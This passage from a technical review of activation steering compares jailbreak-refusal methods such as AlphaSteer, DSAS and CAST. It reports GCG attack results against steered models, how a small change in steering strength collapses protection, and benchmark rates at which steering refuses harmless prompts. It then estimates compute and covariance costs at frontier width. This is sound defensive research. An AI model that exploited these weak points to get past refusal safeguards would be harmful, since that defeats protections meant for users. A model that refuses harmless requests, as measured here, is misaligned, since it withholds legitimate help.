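AlphaSteer kept nearly all the protection of the fixed vector and lost at most 1.7 points of utility. Each maths score is based on only 100 problems, so differences of a point or two mean little. Fine-tuning Llama to refuse, using the same amount of data, gave a defence rate of only 68.6% and lowered utility to 56.9. It also took 20 minutes, compared with 90 seconds for AlphaSteer.

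The benign data included maths problems, which might have explained the good maths scores. Sheng and colleagues removed these problems and refitted the method. Accuracy barely changed on Llama and Gemma, but on Qwen it fell from 95% to 91% on the easier of the two sets.

AlphaSteer did worst on Cipher with Llama, where it refused 63% of the prompts. Llama refused all of them when r was added every time, so r works there, and the most likely explanation is that many Cipher prompts had too low a score. A single linear score can work only if the different attacks share a component that benign prompts lack. In *TERM*, Dang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) plotted Llama-3.1-8B's activations for seven jailbreak families and found them in different regions, some overlapping with benign prompts. They note that a three-dimensional plot can't settle whether the families share a direction in the full space.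 AlphaSteer's results suggest that most of the seven attacks it was tested on do share one.

When scores are low, a small change in the strength λ can greatly change the defence rate. On one of the FlipAttack sets, the rate was 2% at λ = 0.4, 49% at 0.45 and 99% at 0.5, the value Sheng and colleagues chose for Llama. A user who lowered λ a little to preserve benign answers could lose almost all protection against that attack.

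Sheng and colleagues also ran the GCG attack with full access to the steered model. After 200 optimisation steps, the defence rate was 95.5% with AlphaSteer, 79.5% with the fixed vector and 57.5% with no steering. They attribute AlphaSteer's result to the "more complex geometry" the attack has to overcome. I doubt this explanation, because the geometry at each layer consists of one score and one direction. A longer attack aimed at the score would be a more convincing test.

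Some rival methods may have looked worse than they had to. CAST (conditional activation steering) adds a refusal vector only when a similarity score crosses a threshold, and in these tests it got every maths problem wrong on all three models. *ALTSTEER* (Kwon, Lim and colleagues, 2026) independently reports the same fault on Llama-3.1, where CAST's threshold triggered steering on many ordinary maths questions. So the failure is real, but it comes from where CAST's threshold lies and needn't affect every method that uses one.

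The three models in the main experiment have 7 to 9 billion parameters, and the additional tests used smaller ones. Sheng and colleagues state that "the effectiveness on larger models remains unknown" and say the same of large reasoning models.

### A comparison with very little data

Ferrando de las Morenas, Suau and colleagues (2026) reached a less favourable conclusion in *Dynamically Scaled Activation Steering*. Their method, DSAS, adds a gate to any existing intervention. For each token, a logistic classifier estimates from 0 to 1 how much the activation resembles the unwanted kind, and DSAS scales the intervention by that estimate.

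The task was to reduce toxic text, not to refuse jailbreaks. Each training set had only 32 sentences. For each method, the researchers picked the strength that reduced toxicity most while raising perplexity on Wikipedia by at most 5% and lowering accuracy on MMLU, a broad multiple-choice exam, by at most 3%. The table gives the resulting text's toxicity in percent.

| Method | Qwen2.5 1.5B | Gemma 2 2B | Qwen2.5 7B |
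| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| No steering | 25.5 | 18.5 | 29.4 |
| Fixed vector, always added | 13.7 | 4.5 | 14.2 |
| AlphaSteer | 11.4 | 6.9 | 16.3 |
| Fixed vector with DSAS gate | 8.6 | 3.5 | 9.8 |

On two of the three models, AlphaSteer did worse than adding a vector every time. Ferrando de las Morenas and colleagues attribute this to its number of learnable parameters, on the order of d², which they say makes it prone to overfitting as the width grows.

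That count is inconsistent with the rank-one form, because with identical targets the regression determines only the d entries of w, and r comes from a separate average. AlphaSteer and the gated fixed vector are nearly the same intervention, since both add a fixed vector multiplied by a number computed from the activation. For this number, AlphaSteer uses an unbounded score with no constant term, while DSAS fits a classifier on just five principal components and passes its score through a curve that stays between 0 and 1.

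Overfitting is still a plausible cause, for a different reason. A second-moment matrix computed from a few dozen benign sentences has a rank of at most a few dozen, so at the widths of these models, more than 95% of its eigenvalues are exactly zero. If the researchers still took the smallest 60%, they chose arbitrarily among those zeros. The projector would then protect the benign sentences in the sample but do little for new ones.

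The comparison is therefore good evidence that AlphaSteer is a poor choice when data are scarce. It is much weaker evidence about how the method performs with 14,000 benign prompts, and Ferrando de las Morenas and colleagues say they target the low-data setting.

### Benign prompts that resemble attacks

In *PatchBench*, Canesse, Le Bail and colleagues (2026) ran a harder test of selectivity. For each of eight open models, they collected 50 harmful prompts that the model had answered, and checked each failure by hand. A language model then wrote 29 neighbours for each prompt. Nineteen were harmful variants, such as paraphrases and translations, and ten were benign. Five of the benign prompts kept the structure of the original request but had a harmless aim, and the other five reused its alarming words in a harmless context.

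An effective and selective method should refuse the original prompt and its harmful variants but still answer the benign neighbours. In the table, the first number in each cell is the percentage of harmful prompts refused, and the second is the percentage of benign neighbours not refused. AdaSteer adjusts the strength of two vectors for each prompt. The last column shows results for a refusal vector added for every prompt.

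| Model | No steering | AlphaSteer | AdaSteer | CAST | Always steer |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Qwen2.5 3B | 40.1 / 98.6 | 92.5 / 94.2 | 87.9 / 84.4 | 82.5 / 82.4 | 95.6 / 66.8 |
| Mistral 7B | 32.2 / 99.2 | 73.2 / 95.8 | 77.2 / 96.0 | 67.5 / 91.4 | 89.9 / 63.2 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 31.2 / 97.1 | 87.7 / 73.8 | 88.5 / 65.3 | 81.5 / 70.8 | 88.4 / 47.8 |
| Gemma 3 4B | 18.2 / 98.8 | 65.8 / 94.8 | 87.6 / 86.7 | 58.5 / 76.8 | 87.1 / 28.4 |
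| Llama-4-Scout | 18.0 / 98.6 | 79.7 / 74.8 | 73.6 / 84.2 | 44.6 / 94.6 | 62.5 / 94.5 |

On the four smaller models, AlphaSteer averaged 89.7% on benign neighbours, the best of the four steering methods. The null-space constraint seems to make steering more selective. But AlphaSteer refused only about two thirds of the harmful prompts on Gemma, and on Llama 3.1 8B it refused about a quarter of the benign neighbours.

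The Llama result seems to conflict with the original experiment, in which AlphaSteer hardly changed how often the same model answered XSTest. The type of benign prompt probably explains the difference. XSTest contains harmless questions with alarming words, and Canesse and colleagues also found that AlphaSteer lost little on Llama when a benign prompt only reused such words. Most of the losses came from benign prompts with the same structure as a harmful request.

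The formula for w may explain this. The score measures how far an activation departs from the benign sample in the direction typical of the harmful sample. If a prompt format is common in the harmful data and rare in the benign data, the format itself raises the score. Canesse and colleagues drew their benign sample from Alpaca, a set of general instructions, and CoCoNot, a set built to study when models should decline a request. Adding harmless prompts in the same formats as the harmful ones might help.

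AlphaSteer also lowered MMLU accuracy by 2.5 points on Llama, 4.9 on Qwen and about 10 on both Mistral and Gemma. These losses are much larger than the changes in utility that Sheng and colleagues reported, though MMLU was not among their benchmarks. CAST lost at most 3.4 points with a threshold tuned for each model, so its collapse on maths in the earlier experiment was avoidable.

Canesse and colleagues did not reproduce the original setup exactly. They drew the harmful training data from their own benchmark and limited steering to the middle half of the layers, whereas Sheng and colleagues chose layers by how well the size of the steering term separated harmful from benign prompts. A better-tuned version of AlphaSteer might score higher. The AlphaSteer paper does not address this comparison or the one with DSAS.

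A first test at a larger size used Llama-4-Scout, a mixture-of-experts model with 109 billion parameters in total, only some of which are used for each token. With AlphaSteer, the model refused more harmful prompts than with any other method, but it also refused the most benign neighbours, about one in four. With the vector added every time, it refused only about one in twenty of them. Because the test covered one model and one strength per method, these differences could reflect the tuning as much as the model's size. The results show that the construction still induces refusals at this size, but not that it stays selective.

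## What does a full matrix cost to estimate and apply at frontier width?

Estimating and applying one full matrix at one layer takes little memory or compute, even in the largest open models. In Kimi K3, which has 2.8 trillion parameters, the matrix takes up 206 MB and adds about 0.05% to the arithmetic for each token. Resources become a constraint when users edit every layer, treat several parallel residual streams as one long vector, or keep a separate matrix for each of many concepts. GPU memory then usually runs short before compute does.

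LEACE and AlphaSteer can often apply their edits as a few vectors. The resources needed to apply a full matrix, described below, therefore matter mainly for conceptors, covariance matching and other edits that need the whole matrix. The resources needed for estimation matter for all of these methods, including LEACE and AlphaSteer.

### How wide the largest models are

Kimi K3, from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, has 93 layers and a width of 7,168, according to the company's model card, *Kimi K3*. DeepSeek-V4-Pro and Moonshot AI's earlier one-trillion-parameter model, described in *Kimi K2* (2025), have the same width. All three are mixture-of-experts models.

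| Model | Parameters | Active per token | Layers | Width |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Kimi K3 | 2.8 trillion | 104 billion | 93 | 7,168 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 1.6 trillion | 49 billion | 61 | 7,168 |
| Kimi K2 | 1 trillion | 32 billion | 61 | 7,168 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 284 billion | 13 billion | 43 | 4,096 |

Width grows much more slowly than the number of parameters. According to *The Capability Convergence Hypothesis* (2026), Kimi K3 has 58 times as many parameters as Kimi-Linear, a Moonshot AI model with a similar pattern of layers. Kimi-Linear's width is 2,304, and a d-by-d matrix for K3 has fewer than ten times as many entries as one for Kimi-Linear.

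Like DeepSeek-V4-Pro, GLM-5.3-Flash keeps parallel residual streams. It has 320 billion parameters and a width of only 4,096, but it has four streams, so its full state has 16,384 coordinates, according to *Shallow Encoding Emits Deep Memories* (2026).

Closed laboratories rarely publish such figures. A table in *K2-Horizon* (2026) compares open and closed models but gives parameter counts only for the open ones. *Incompressible Knowledge Probes* (2026) estimates a model's size from how much factual knowledge it has. For four Moonshot AI models with one trillion parameters each, its estimates range from 0.68 to 1.4 trillion. Even an exact parameter count would not determine a model's width, so the calculations here may not carry over to the closed models.

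### The arithmetic for one matrix

The table lists the resources one matrix requires at three lengths: the width of the largest open models, the full state of GLM-5.3-Flash, and the full state of DeepSeek-V4-Pro if it has four streams.

| | 7,168 | 16,384 | 28,672 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Entries | 51 million | 268 million | 822 million |
| Size in 32-bit numbers | 206 MB | 1.07 GB | 3.29 GB |
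| Size in 16-bit numbers | 103 MB | 537 MB | 1.64 GB |
| Operations to accumulate a million tokens | 103 trillion | 537 trillion | 1,644 trillion |
| Operations for an eigendecomposition | 3.3 trillion | 40 trillion | 212 trillion |
| Operations to apply it to one token | 103 million | 537 million | 1.64 billion |

Accumulating a second-moment matrix means multiplying each coordinate of an activation by every coordinate and adding the products to a running total. This takes about 2d² operations per token, the same as applying a matrix once. A GPU that sustains 100 trillion operations a second would process a million tokens at width 7,168 in about a second. Running Kimi K3 on those tokens to produce the activations takes about 2,000 times as much arithmetic.

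The eigendecomposition figures assume 9d³ operations, a common estimate for finding all the eigenvalues and eigenvectors of a symmetric matrix. Doubling the width d multiplies this count by eight. Eigendecomposition uses a GPU less efficiently than matrix multiplication does, so it takes longer than a multiplication with the same number of operations.

*Contrastive Conceptor Activation Steering (COAST)* (Miao, Kim and colleagues, 2026) reports times for a similar calculation at a smaller width. It uses conceptors to steer models that control robots. Building a conceptor requires inverting a d-by-d matrix, which also takes cubic time, and took two to three seconds at a width of 1,536. Cubic scaling gives roughly 3.5 to 5 minutes at 7,168 and 40 to 60 minutes at 16,384. At a width of 7,168, all 93 layers of Kimi K3 would take five to eight hours in sequence, but an engineer can run them in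 parallel and has to do this only once.

Trying another value of the conceptor's constant c doesn't require a new eigendecomposition. The eigenvectors stay the same and only the factors λ/(λ + c) change. COAST can't take full advantage of this, because it combines one conceptor for successful robot runs with another for failures:

C = (C_s⁻¹ + (I − C_f)⁻¹ − I)⁻¹

C_s is the conceptor for successes, and C_f is the conceptor for failures. The combined matrix C keeps mainly the directions that are strong in successes and weak in failures. C_s and C_f generally have different eigenvectors, so each new constant requires inverting the combined matrix again.

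Solving the linear system for LEACE's two-vector form takes about d³/3 operations, a small fraction of the cost of an eigendecomposition.

### Keeping a sum instead of the activations

A researcher can save every activation and compute the covariance later, or add each activation to a running total and discard it. In BF16, one activation at width 7,168 takes 14,336 bytes. The 32-bit covariance matrix takes as much space as 14,336 activations, which is about the number of benign prompts Sheng and colleagues used for AlphaSteer. Saving the activations takes less space only when there are fewer than that.

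Short recordings of activations take much less storage than full matrices. *Distributed Interpretability and Control for Large Language Models* (Desai, Huang and Zhu, 2026) calculates that a recording of 1,500 tokens at all 80 layers of a model with a width of 8,192 takes about 2 GB. Storing 80 full matrices in 32-bit numbers would take 21.5 GB.

Long recordings take much more storage. The interpretability company Goodfire recorded activations from one layer of Kimi K2 Thinking, a reasoning version of Kimi K2, on 3 billion tokens. They filled about 33 TB after compression, according to Goodfire's *Interpretability Infrastructure at Frontier Scale*. A running second-moment matrix for the same layer would have taken 206 MB, about 160,000 times less.

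Goodfire kept all the individual activations because it needed them to train a sparse autoencoder, a network that breaks activations into a large set of interpretable features. Estimating a covariance requires only the sum of the activations and the sum of their products.

Moving activations off the GPU is also harder than adding them up on the GPU. On one machine with eight GPUs, Goodfire processed 14,000 tokens a second, so a single layer produced about 200 MB of activations a second. At the same rate, Kimi K3's 93 layers would produce nearly 19 GB a second. *Enabling Performant and Flexible Model-Internal Observability for LLM Inference* (Yu, Xiong et al., 2026) describes a system that copies activations out in the background. It slowed batch processing by 0.4% to 6.8%, but if activations arrive faster than the link to the CPU can carry them, the system has to stall the model or drop data.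 Keeping a running total on the GPU avoids this problem because the matrix leaves the GPU only once, at the end.

The total needs enough digits to register each addition. A total that grows by 1 at a time stops growing at 256 in BF16 and at about 16.8 million in 32-bit numbers. A program that added tokens one by one could therefore hit the 32-bit limit long before it reached 3 billion. It can avoid this by summing a few thousand tokens at a time and adding each sum to the total, or by keeping the total in 64-bit numbers, which doubles the size of the matrix to 411 MB. Miao and colleagues did their matrix calculations in 64 bits and converted the result to BF16 just before applying it.

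The main drawback of a running total is that researchers can't separate it into its parts afterwards, so if they find that some prompts had the wrong label, they must run the model again. Keeping a separate total for each dataset or class reduces this risk, since totals can be added together later, but each additional total takes 206 MB per layer.

### Applying the matrix at every layer

In a forward pass, each active parameter is used in roughly one multiplication and one addition per token. The matrix's extra arithmetic, as a share of the total, is therefore roughly its number of entries divided by the number of active parameters. This estimate leaves out comparing each token with earlier ones, so the true share is smaller when the context is long.

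| Edit | One layer | All layers |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Kimi K3 | 0.05% | 4.6% |
| Kimi K2 | 0.16% | 9.8% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro, blended input | 0.10% | 6.4% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro, same matrix on each of four streams | 0.42% | 26% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro, one matrix for the full state | 1.7% | 102% |

Exact matrices become impractical in the last row, where applying a matrix of width 28,672 at each of the 61 layers would take more arithmetic than running the model.

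There is a cheaper way to edit all four streams. In *DeepSeek-V4*, a layer updates the streams as

X′ = BX + cF(aX)

The rows of X are the streams, and a, B and c hold small sets of weights for mixing whole streams. An intervention matrix instead combines the coordinates within a stream. With the mixing weights held fixed, multiplying every stream by the same 7,168-wide matrix therefore has the same effect on the blended input as multiplying the blend itself. Applying this shared matrix to every stream takes a quarter of the arithmetic of a full-state matrix and a sixteenth of the memory, but it can't use correlations between streams. The edit also changes the mixing weights somewhat, because the model computes them from X.

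The shares rise when a model uses fewer parameters per token. According to *DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash* (2026), the newer V4.1-Flash activates 8 or 16 billion, compared with 49 billion for V4-Pro, although V4.1-Flash's base model performs about as well.

Counting arithmetic operations can also understate the delay. When a model generates text for only a few users, a GPU spends most of its time fetching weights from memory. DeepSeek-V4 stores its routed experts, the sub-networks that each token can be sent to, in 4-bit numbers, while a BF16 matrix uses 16 bits per entry. A BF16 matrix at every layer would add 26% to the data fetched for a single request if all of V4-Pro's active weights were 4-bit, and 6.4% if they were all 16-bit. The real figure is between the two, and it falls as more users share a batch, because the GPU fetches each intervention matrix once for the whole batch but fetches more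 experts as the number of tokens grows.

### Hooks can cost more than the multiplication

Researchers usually apply an intervention with a hook, a function that runs whenever a chosen layer finishes. Miao and colleagues measured the overhead of this approach on the robot-control model π0.5, steering a single layer of width 1,024 on one NVIDIA B200 GPU. The hook ran ten times per call to the model, once for each round of calculation.

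| Intervention | Median time per call | Added time |
| --- | --- | --- |
| None | 127.1 ms | – |
| Add a steering vector | 158.6 ms | 31.5 ms |
| Add a vector built from autoencoder features | 157.4 ms | 30.3 ms |
| Multiply by a full matrix | 158.0 ms | 30.9 ms |

The matrix took no longer than the vectors. Miao and colleagues separately estimate that the multiplication itself takes less than 0.1 ms per round on an A100 GPU, or under 1 ms per call. They attribute the other 30 ms to the fixed overhead of calling the hook.

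That is about 3 ms for each use of the hook, which is long for a simple function call. More likely, the hook forced the software out of a faster, precompiled mode. Yu and colleagues describe this effect in language-model software, but the COAST experiment did not test for it. In another appendix, the COAST paper also reports a total overhead of less than 1%. That figure fits the multiplication alone but conflicts with the 24% in the timing test.

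The multiplication should still take little time at width 7,168. An A100 can read about 2 trillion bytes a second from memory, so it needs about 0.05 ms to fetch a 103 MB matrix. If one GPU fetched a full matrix at each of 93 layers, this would add nearly 5 ms to each generated token.

Tests on language models also show a large fixed overhead. Xu, Mei and colleagues (2025) built EasySteer, a steering library on top of vLLM, a program for running language models. They added vectors of zeros to a model with 1.5 billion parameters and measured its speed on outputs of up to 2,048 tokens. For a single request, steering one layer reduced the speed by 13.6%, and steering all 28 layers reduced it by 16.2%. With many requests in a batch, the reductions were 4.2% and 6.5%. EasySteer was still 10.8 and 22.3 times as fast as two older steering libraries in the batch test. These experiments used vectors,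 so they measure the overhead of intervening in the model but not the time needed to apply a large matrix.

### What a serving engine has to keep track of

Hooks are slow partly because of CUDA graphs. A CUDA graph is a recorded sequence of GPU operations that an engine such as vLLM can replay without waiting for the CPU. The recording fixes shapes and memory addresses in advance, so an ordinary Python hook cannot run inside it.

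*ORIGAMI* (Blum, Silberstein and David, 2026) records the interventions as part of the CUDA graph. This reduced throughput by an average of 1.84% across nine applications, mostly probes and vector edits, on models of up to 123 billion parameters. When steering one layer of Llama-3.1-8B, ORIGAMI increased the time between tokens by 1.2%. NNsight increased it by 154% and TransformerLens by 443%; both are research tools that run without CUDA graphs.

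In *vLLM Hook v1*, Ko, Fang and colleagues (2026) build steering into CUDA graphs by default and let each request choose its own steering method, strength, layers and vector, but they still advise developers to use as few hooks as possible. EasySteer can also use CUDA graphs for simple vectors. For more complex interventions, which may well include a full matrix, it leaves the graph partway through, and Blum and colleagues put the resulting loss of throughput at up to 39%.

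vLLM-Lens, an open-source plug-in for vLLM, supports models spread over several machines. When it recorded one layer of a model with 30 billion parameters, it ran about 20% slower than vLLM alone. Its developers have also used it to run three lie-detection probes on Kimi-K2.5, a model with one trillion parameters, over four machines.

An engine also joins tokens from many users' requests into one long array and changes the mix at every step. To steer only some users' requests, the system has to track which rows belong to which user. ORIGAMI keeps a table with one bit for each request-intervention pair, and the GPU reads this table as it runs. An operator can also switch an intervention off for everyone in microseconds, whereas restarting the engine takes 28 seconds for Llama-3.1-8B and about a minute for larger models.

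Shared prompts complicate this because engines save and reuse the intermediate results for text that many requests have in common, such as a long system prompt. If one user's intervention changes those results, the engine should not reuse them for a user without it. ORIGAMI does not yet support different interventions for requests that share saved results.

A very large model must also be split across GPUs. Goodfire ran Kimi K2 Thinking on eight, each with a slice of every layer's weights. It recorded activations just after the GPUs combined their partial results, because every GPU then holds the complete vector. An intervention can be applied at the same point. If each GPU keeps its own copy of the matrix, none has to wait for the others, but the BF16 matrices for all of Kimi K3's layers would take up 9.6 GB on every GPU. Splitting each matrix eight ways cuts this to 1.2 GB but requires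 an extra exchange of data at every layer.

The engine also uses that memory for the saved keys and values that let the model refer back to earlier tokens. Blum and colleagues measured the effect on Llama-3.1-70B with five sparse autoencoders that took up 11.5 GB on each GPU. A full BF16 matrix for each of that model's 80 layers would take up a similar amount, 10.7 GB. In a test with long prompts and answers, switching off the autoencoders' calculations raised the rate of completed requests by 12%. Returning their memory to the engine raised it by a further 20%, and the number of requests running at once grew from about 35 to about 50. Editing every layer could therefore slow the engine more by taking up memory than by adding multiplications.

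### Can the matrix be built into the weights?

Postmus and Abreu suggest a way to apply a conceptor C without adding computation to each forward pass. The next step after C is usually a multiplication by the weights that produce the attention mechanism's queries, keys and values. If W is one of these weight matrices, an engineer can compute WC once and use it in place of W. In a modern transformer this substitution is not exact, because W is not the only component that uses the activation and there are other operations between C and W.

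The first obstacle is normalisation. Most recent models rescale an activation before a layer reads it:

N(h) = g ⊙ h / s(h)

Here s(h) is the root-mean-square size of the coordinates, g is a fixed list of scaling factors, and ⊙ multiplies coordinate by coordinate. An engineer can absorb g into the weights, but not s(h), which depends on the activation. With a hook, the model divides by s(Ch), the size after the edit, whereas with fused weights it divides by s(h), the size before the edit. The fused result is therefore s(Ch)/s(h) times the intended one.

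In the two-dimensional example from the first section, the conceptor turned (4, 2) into (2.9, 1.9), reducing its length from 4.47 to 3.47. The fused queries, keys and values would therefore be about 22% too short. Attention scores multiply queries by keys, so if both shrink by this factor, the scores fall to 60% of their intended size, unless the model normalises queries and keys again. Correcting the factor requires s(Ch), and computing that exactly for each token generally requires the matrix multiplication that fusion was meant to avoid.

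The skip connection, the path that carries the running vector past each layer, causes a larger error. A hook on the residual stream changes h to Ch before the layer adds its own result, which gives

Ch + F(Ch)

Fused weights change only what the layer reads. Even with perfect normalisation, they give

h + F(Ch)

The difference, h − Ch, is the part the conceptor was supposed to remove. It stays in the residual stream, where every later layer can read it. Fusing C only into the query, key and value weights also leaves out the layer's feed-forward block, which reads the stream separately. This is a serious failure for a safety edit, since the information it should suppress is still available to most of the model.

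Newer architectures have similar gaps even with a hook. In DeepSeek-V4, editing a layer's blended input leaves the streams unchanged, so the unedited state passes on through BX. In Kimi K3, later layers can read the residual streams of earlier layers directly, as *The Capability Convergence Hypothesis* points out, so an edit at one layer doesn't stop them from reading an unedited state.

Fusion does work for a projector applied everywhere. Suppose the intervention projects the stream with the same matrix P after every layer. If h has already passed through P, then Ph = h, and so

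P(h + F(h)) = h + PF(h)

An engineer can then multiply P into the token embedding table and the weights that write each layer's output. Arditi and colleagues used this to build directional ablation into a model's weights. It also works for oblique projectors, provided that P is the same at every layer and no constant is added. It fails for a conceptor, because applying a conceptor twice shrinks the activation twice.

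In a mixture-of-experts model, this may mean editing many weights. Kimi K3 has 896 experts per layer but would need far fewer edits than that. The routed experts, which the model selects from for each token, work in a space of 3,584 dimensions, and the model projects their combined output back to 7,168, according to SemiAnalysis' *Kimi K3 inference benchmarks*. It would be enough to edit that projection, the output weights of the two shared experts and the attention output weights. Any edited weights stored in 4 bits must then be rounded again, which can restore a little of the removed direction.

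Fused weights also apply to every request. Postmus and Abreu acknowledge that switching a conceptor on and off adds overhead when a batch holds more than one request. An operator who wants to steer the model for only some users would need a second copy of the affected weights.

### Many concepts at once

The number of matrices in memory depends on who chooses the concepts. If every request gets the same edits at the same point, an engineer can multiply the matrices together in advance and apply only the product. Editing twenty concepts then takes no more computation per token than editing one. The order of the edits can matter, though, and an edit may partly undo an earlier one.

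If users or automatic detectors choose the concepts separately for each request, the GPU has to keep every matrix ready. With 64 concepts at a width of 7,168, one layer needs 6.6 GB in BF16, and all 93 layers of Kimi K3 need 612 GB. Processing is also slower, because requests that use different matrices can't share one fetch from memory. Precomputing the products would not help much, since 64 concepts have too many possible combinations.

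Searching for good settings creates the same problem before deployment. For one set of robot tasks, Miao and colleagues stored conceptors for ten tasks, four layers and five values of the constant, with three matrices for each combination. These 600 matrices take 2.5 GB before compression at a width of 1,024, and would take 123 GB at 7,168.

Estimation takes less data and storage when a method can reuse statistics across concepts. LEACE and MidSteer can reuse one covariance matrix per layer, so adding 64 two-class concepts means storing fewer than a million extra numbers per layer. Conceptors and covariance matching describe how each concept's activations spread out, so each new concept needs another matrix and enough activations to estimate it.

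## How many activations does a reliable covariance estimate need?

A reliable estimate needs from about a thousand to several million activations, depending on which part of the covariance matrix the intervention uses. If only the directions of greatest variance matter, the number depends on how quickly the eigenvalues fall and hardly at all on the model's width. LEACE and null-space methods also use the small eigenvalues. Estimating the variance in every direction to within 10% takes about 420 independent activations per coordinate, or 3 million at a width of 7,168. There is enough ordinary text to supply that many, but there aren't enough harmful prompts.

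### Directions the sample never reaches

Each activation h contributes hhᵀ to the second-moment matrix. Every column of hhᵀ is a multiple of h, so hhᵀ has rank one, and a sum of n such products has rank at most n. A sample covariance matrix has rank at most n − 1, because the n deviations from the sample mean add up to zero.

Triantafyllopoulos, Cho and colleagues (2026), in *Conceptors for Semantic Steering*, used 200 sentences per concept. Gemma-2-2B's activations have 2,304 dimensions, so a sample of this size has no component in at least 2,104 directions, or 91% of the space, and the conceptor sets those directions to zero. The conceptor's scaling factors added up to between 196.4 and 197.8 for sentiment, political leaning and depression, out of a possible 200. Triantafyllopoulos and colleagues interpret this sum as the number of directions a concept occupies, and its slight rise from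 sentiment to depression as a sign of growing complexity. But sums this close to 200 mostly reflect the number of sentences, and a larger sample would probably have raised all three.

### How sampling spreads the eigenvalues

Collecting more activations than there are coordinates gets rid of the zeros, but the eigenvalues are still distorted. Suppose the true covariance is the identity, so that every eigenvalue is 1. The Marchenko–Pastur law, a 1967 result about large random matrices, gives the range of the sample eigenvalues for independent data:

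(1 − √(d/n))² to (1 + √(d/n))²

| Activations per coordinate | Activations at width 7,168 | Smallest eigenvalue | Largest eigenvalue |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 7,168 | 0 | 4 |
| 4 | 28,672 | 0.25 | 2.25 |
| 10 | 71,680 | 0.47 | 1.73 |
| 100 | 716,800 | 0.81 | 1.21 |
| 420 | 3.0 million | 0.90 | 1.10 |

If activations have equal variance in every direction, a covariance estimate from four activations per coordinate will still show nine times as much variance in some directions as in others.

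This happens because the eigenvectors depend on the sample. Along a direction chosen in advance, 28,672 Gaussian activations give the variance to within about 0.8%. But the top eigenvector is the direction in which the sample happens to vary most, and in 7,168 dimensions some direction always looks far more variable than it is. Similarly, the bottom eigenvector looks far less variable than it is.

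### When effective rank replaces width

Real spectra are not flat, which can make estimation much easier. Koltchinskii and Lounici (2014), in *Concentration Inequalities and Moment Bounds for Sample Covariance Operators*, proved that for independent Gaussian data with mean zero, the expected error in spectral norm is, up to constant factors,

‖S‖ · max(√(r/n), r/n)

Here ‖S‖ is the largest eigenvalue of the true covariance, and r is the effective rank, the trace divided by that eigenvalue. The width does not appear in the bound. The result bounds the error from below as well as above, so a better proof could not remove the dependence on r.

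At a width of 7,168, a flat spectrum has an r of 7,168. If each eigenvalue is instead 0.9 times the one before, the trace is ten times the largest eigenvalue, so r is 10. With the constant set to 1, estimating the covariance to within 10% of the largest eigenvalue takes 100r activations, which is 716,800 for the flat spectrum and 1,000 for the decaying one. The true constant is larger. For the flat spectrum, it is about 4, based on the Marchenko–Pastur range.

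The bound limits the error only relative to the largest eigenvalue. In the decaying example, 22 eigenvalues are above 10% of the largest, so an error of the permitted size could be as large as any of the other 7,146.

Ostrovskii and Rudi (2019), in *Affine Invariant Covariance Estimation for Heavy-Tailed Distributions*, give a stricter guarantee, that the estimated variance in every direction is within a factor of 1 ± ε of the true variance. Here ε is proportional to √(d log d / n), so the number of activations needed, n, again depends on the width d. Whitening does not change the ratio of estimated to true variance, so by this standard every full-rank covariance is as hard to estimate as one with a flat spectrum.

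Null-space methods are especially sensitive to sampling error, because they pick directions for their low variance in the sample. Sheng and colleagues used about 14,000 benign prompts at a width of 4,096, or 3.4 per coordinate. At that ratio, the true variance in some directions can be nearly five times the sample variance, even if the activations are independent and Gaussian. LEACE is less sensitive. With n activations of width d, if the difference in means is known, the mean squared change LEACE makes is about 1/(1 − d/n) times the ideal, which is a third too much at n = 4d and 1% too much at n = 100d.

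### Measured spectra

The best direct measurements of activation spectra come from *Dimensional Collapse in Transformer Attention Outputs* (Wang, Ge and colleagues, 2025). They collected 10 million activations of each type from several models and found that the residual stream had an "effective rank" of about 90% of its width, compared with about 60% for attention outputs.

Their effective rank differs from the r in the bound. It scales the square roots of the eigenvalues to sum to 1 and takes the exponential of their entropy, which gives the long tail of small eigenvalues much more weight than r does. If the eigenvalues at a width of 4,096 were 1, 1/2, 1/3 and so on, the effective rank would be about 3,140, or 77% of the width, while r would be only 8.9. A residual stream with an effective rank of 90% of the width could therefore still have a small r.

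The spectrum also depends on the model and the text. By the entropy measure, the residual stream in the middle layer of Qwen3-8B had 3,140 effective dimensions out of 4,096 on Chinese text, but 2,000 on code. Qwen3-4B had 990 out of 2,560 on mostly English text. A covariance estimated from one kind of text may therefore be inaccurate for another, no matter how large the sample is.

Wang and colleagues checked their sample size by repeating one measurement on five separate sets of 10 million tokens. No singular value varied by more than about 0.5% between runs. This agreement does not rule out Marchenko–Pastur spreading, which would distort every run in the same way. But 10 million tokens is about 2,400 per coordinate, and at that ratio a flat spectrum would spread by only about 4% if the tokens were independent.

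In *When do spectral gradient updates help in deep learning?*, Davis and Drusvyatskiy (2025) studied the ratio in the bound, which they call the stable rank, but without subtracting the mean. They proved that in a randomly initialised transformer, the stable rank of the activations entering each block's weights stays below a limit that depends on depth and token frequencies but not on width. When they trained a small GPT model, the stable rank of its feed-forward activations stayed far below the maximum of 3,072. These results are encouraging for large models, but a large mean can make the stable rank low even if the activations vary widely around it.

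*Spectral Scaling Laws in Language Models* (Jha and Reagen, 2025) examines the effect of width after training, using models of 70 to 250 million parameters with feed-forward layers of eight different widths. It reports the participation ratio, which is the squared sum of the eigenvalues divided by the sum of their squares and is never smaller than r. Doubling the width raised this ratio by only 33% to 52%, according to the fitted curves, while an entropy-based rank roughly doubled. The extra width mostly added directions with little variance. If the same holds for residual streams, estimating the leading directions takes only modestly more data in a wide model than in a narrow one, while estimating the small eigenvalues takes data in proportion to width. The fits for the participation ratio were noisy, and the models were thousands of times smaller than Kimi K3.

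### A few very large coordinates

A single token can dominate the covariance spectrum because transformers often develop massive activations. *The Life Cycle of a Massive Activation* (2026) describes these as extreme, nearly constant values in a few fixed coordinates of the activation vector, mostly on the first token or on delimiters.

Queipo-de-Llano, Arroyo and colleagues (2025) showed in *Attention Sinks and Compression Valleys in LLMs* that the largest eigenvalue of the second-moment matrix is at least M/(M + R) of the trace, where M is the squared length of the first token's activation and R is the sum of the squared lengths of the others. If the first of 1,000 tokens has an activation 1,000 times as long as each of the others, that share is 99.9%, and r is barely above 1. In Llama 3 8B, the entropy of the spectrum fell to 0.02 bits in the layers with massive activations. When they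 removed the part of the first layer's output that creates the massive activations, the entropy stayed at 0.4 to 0.5 bits.

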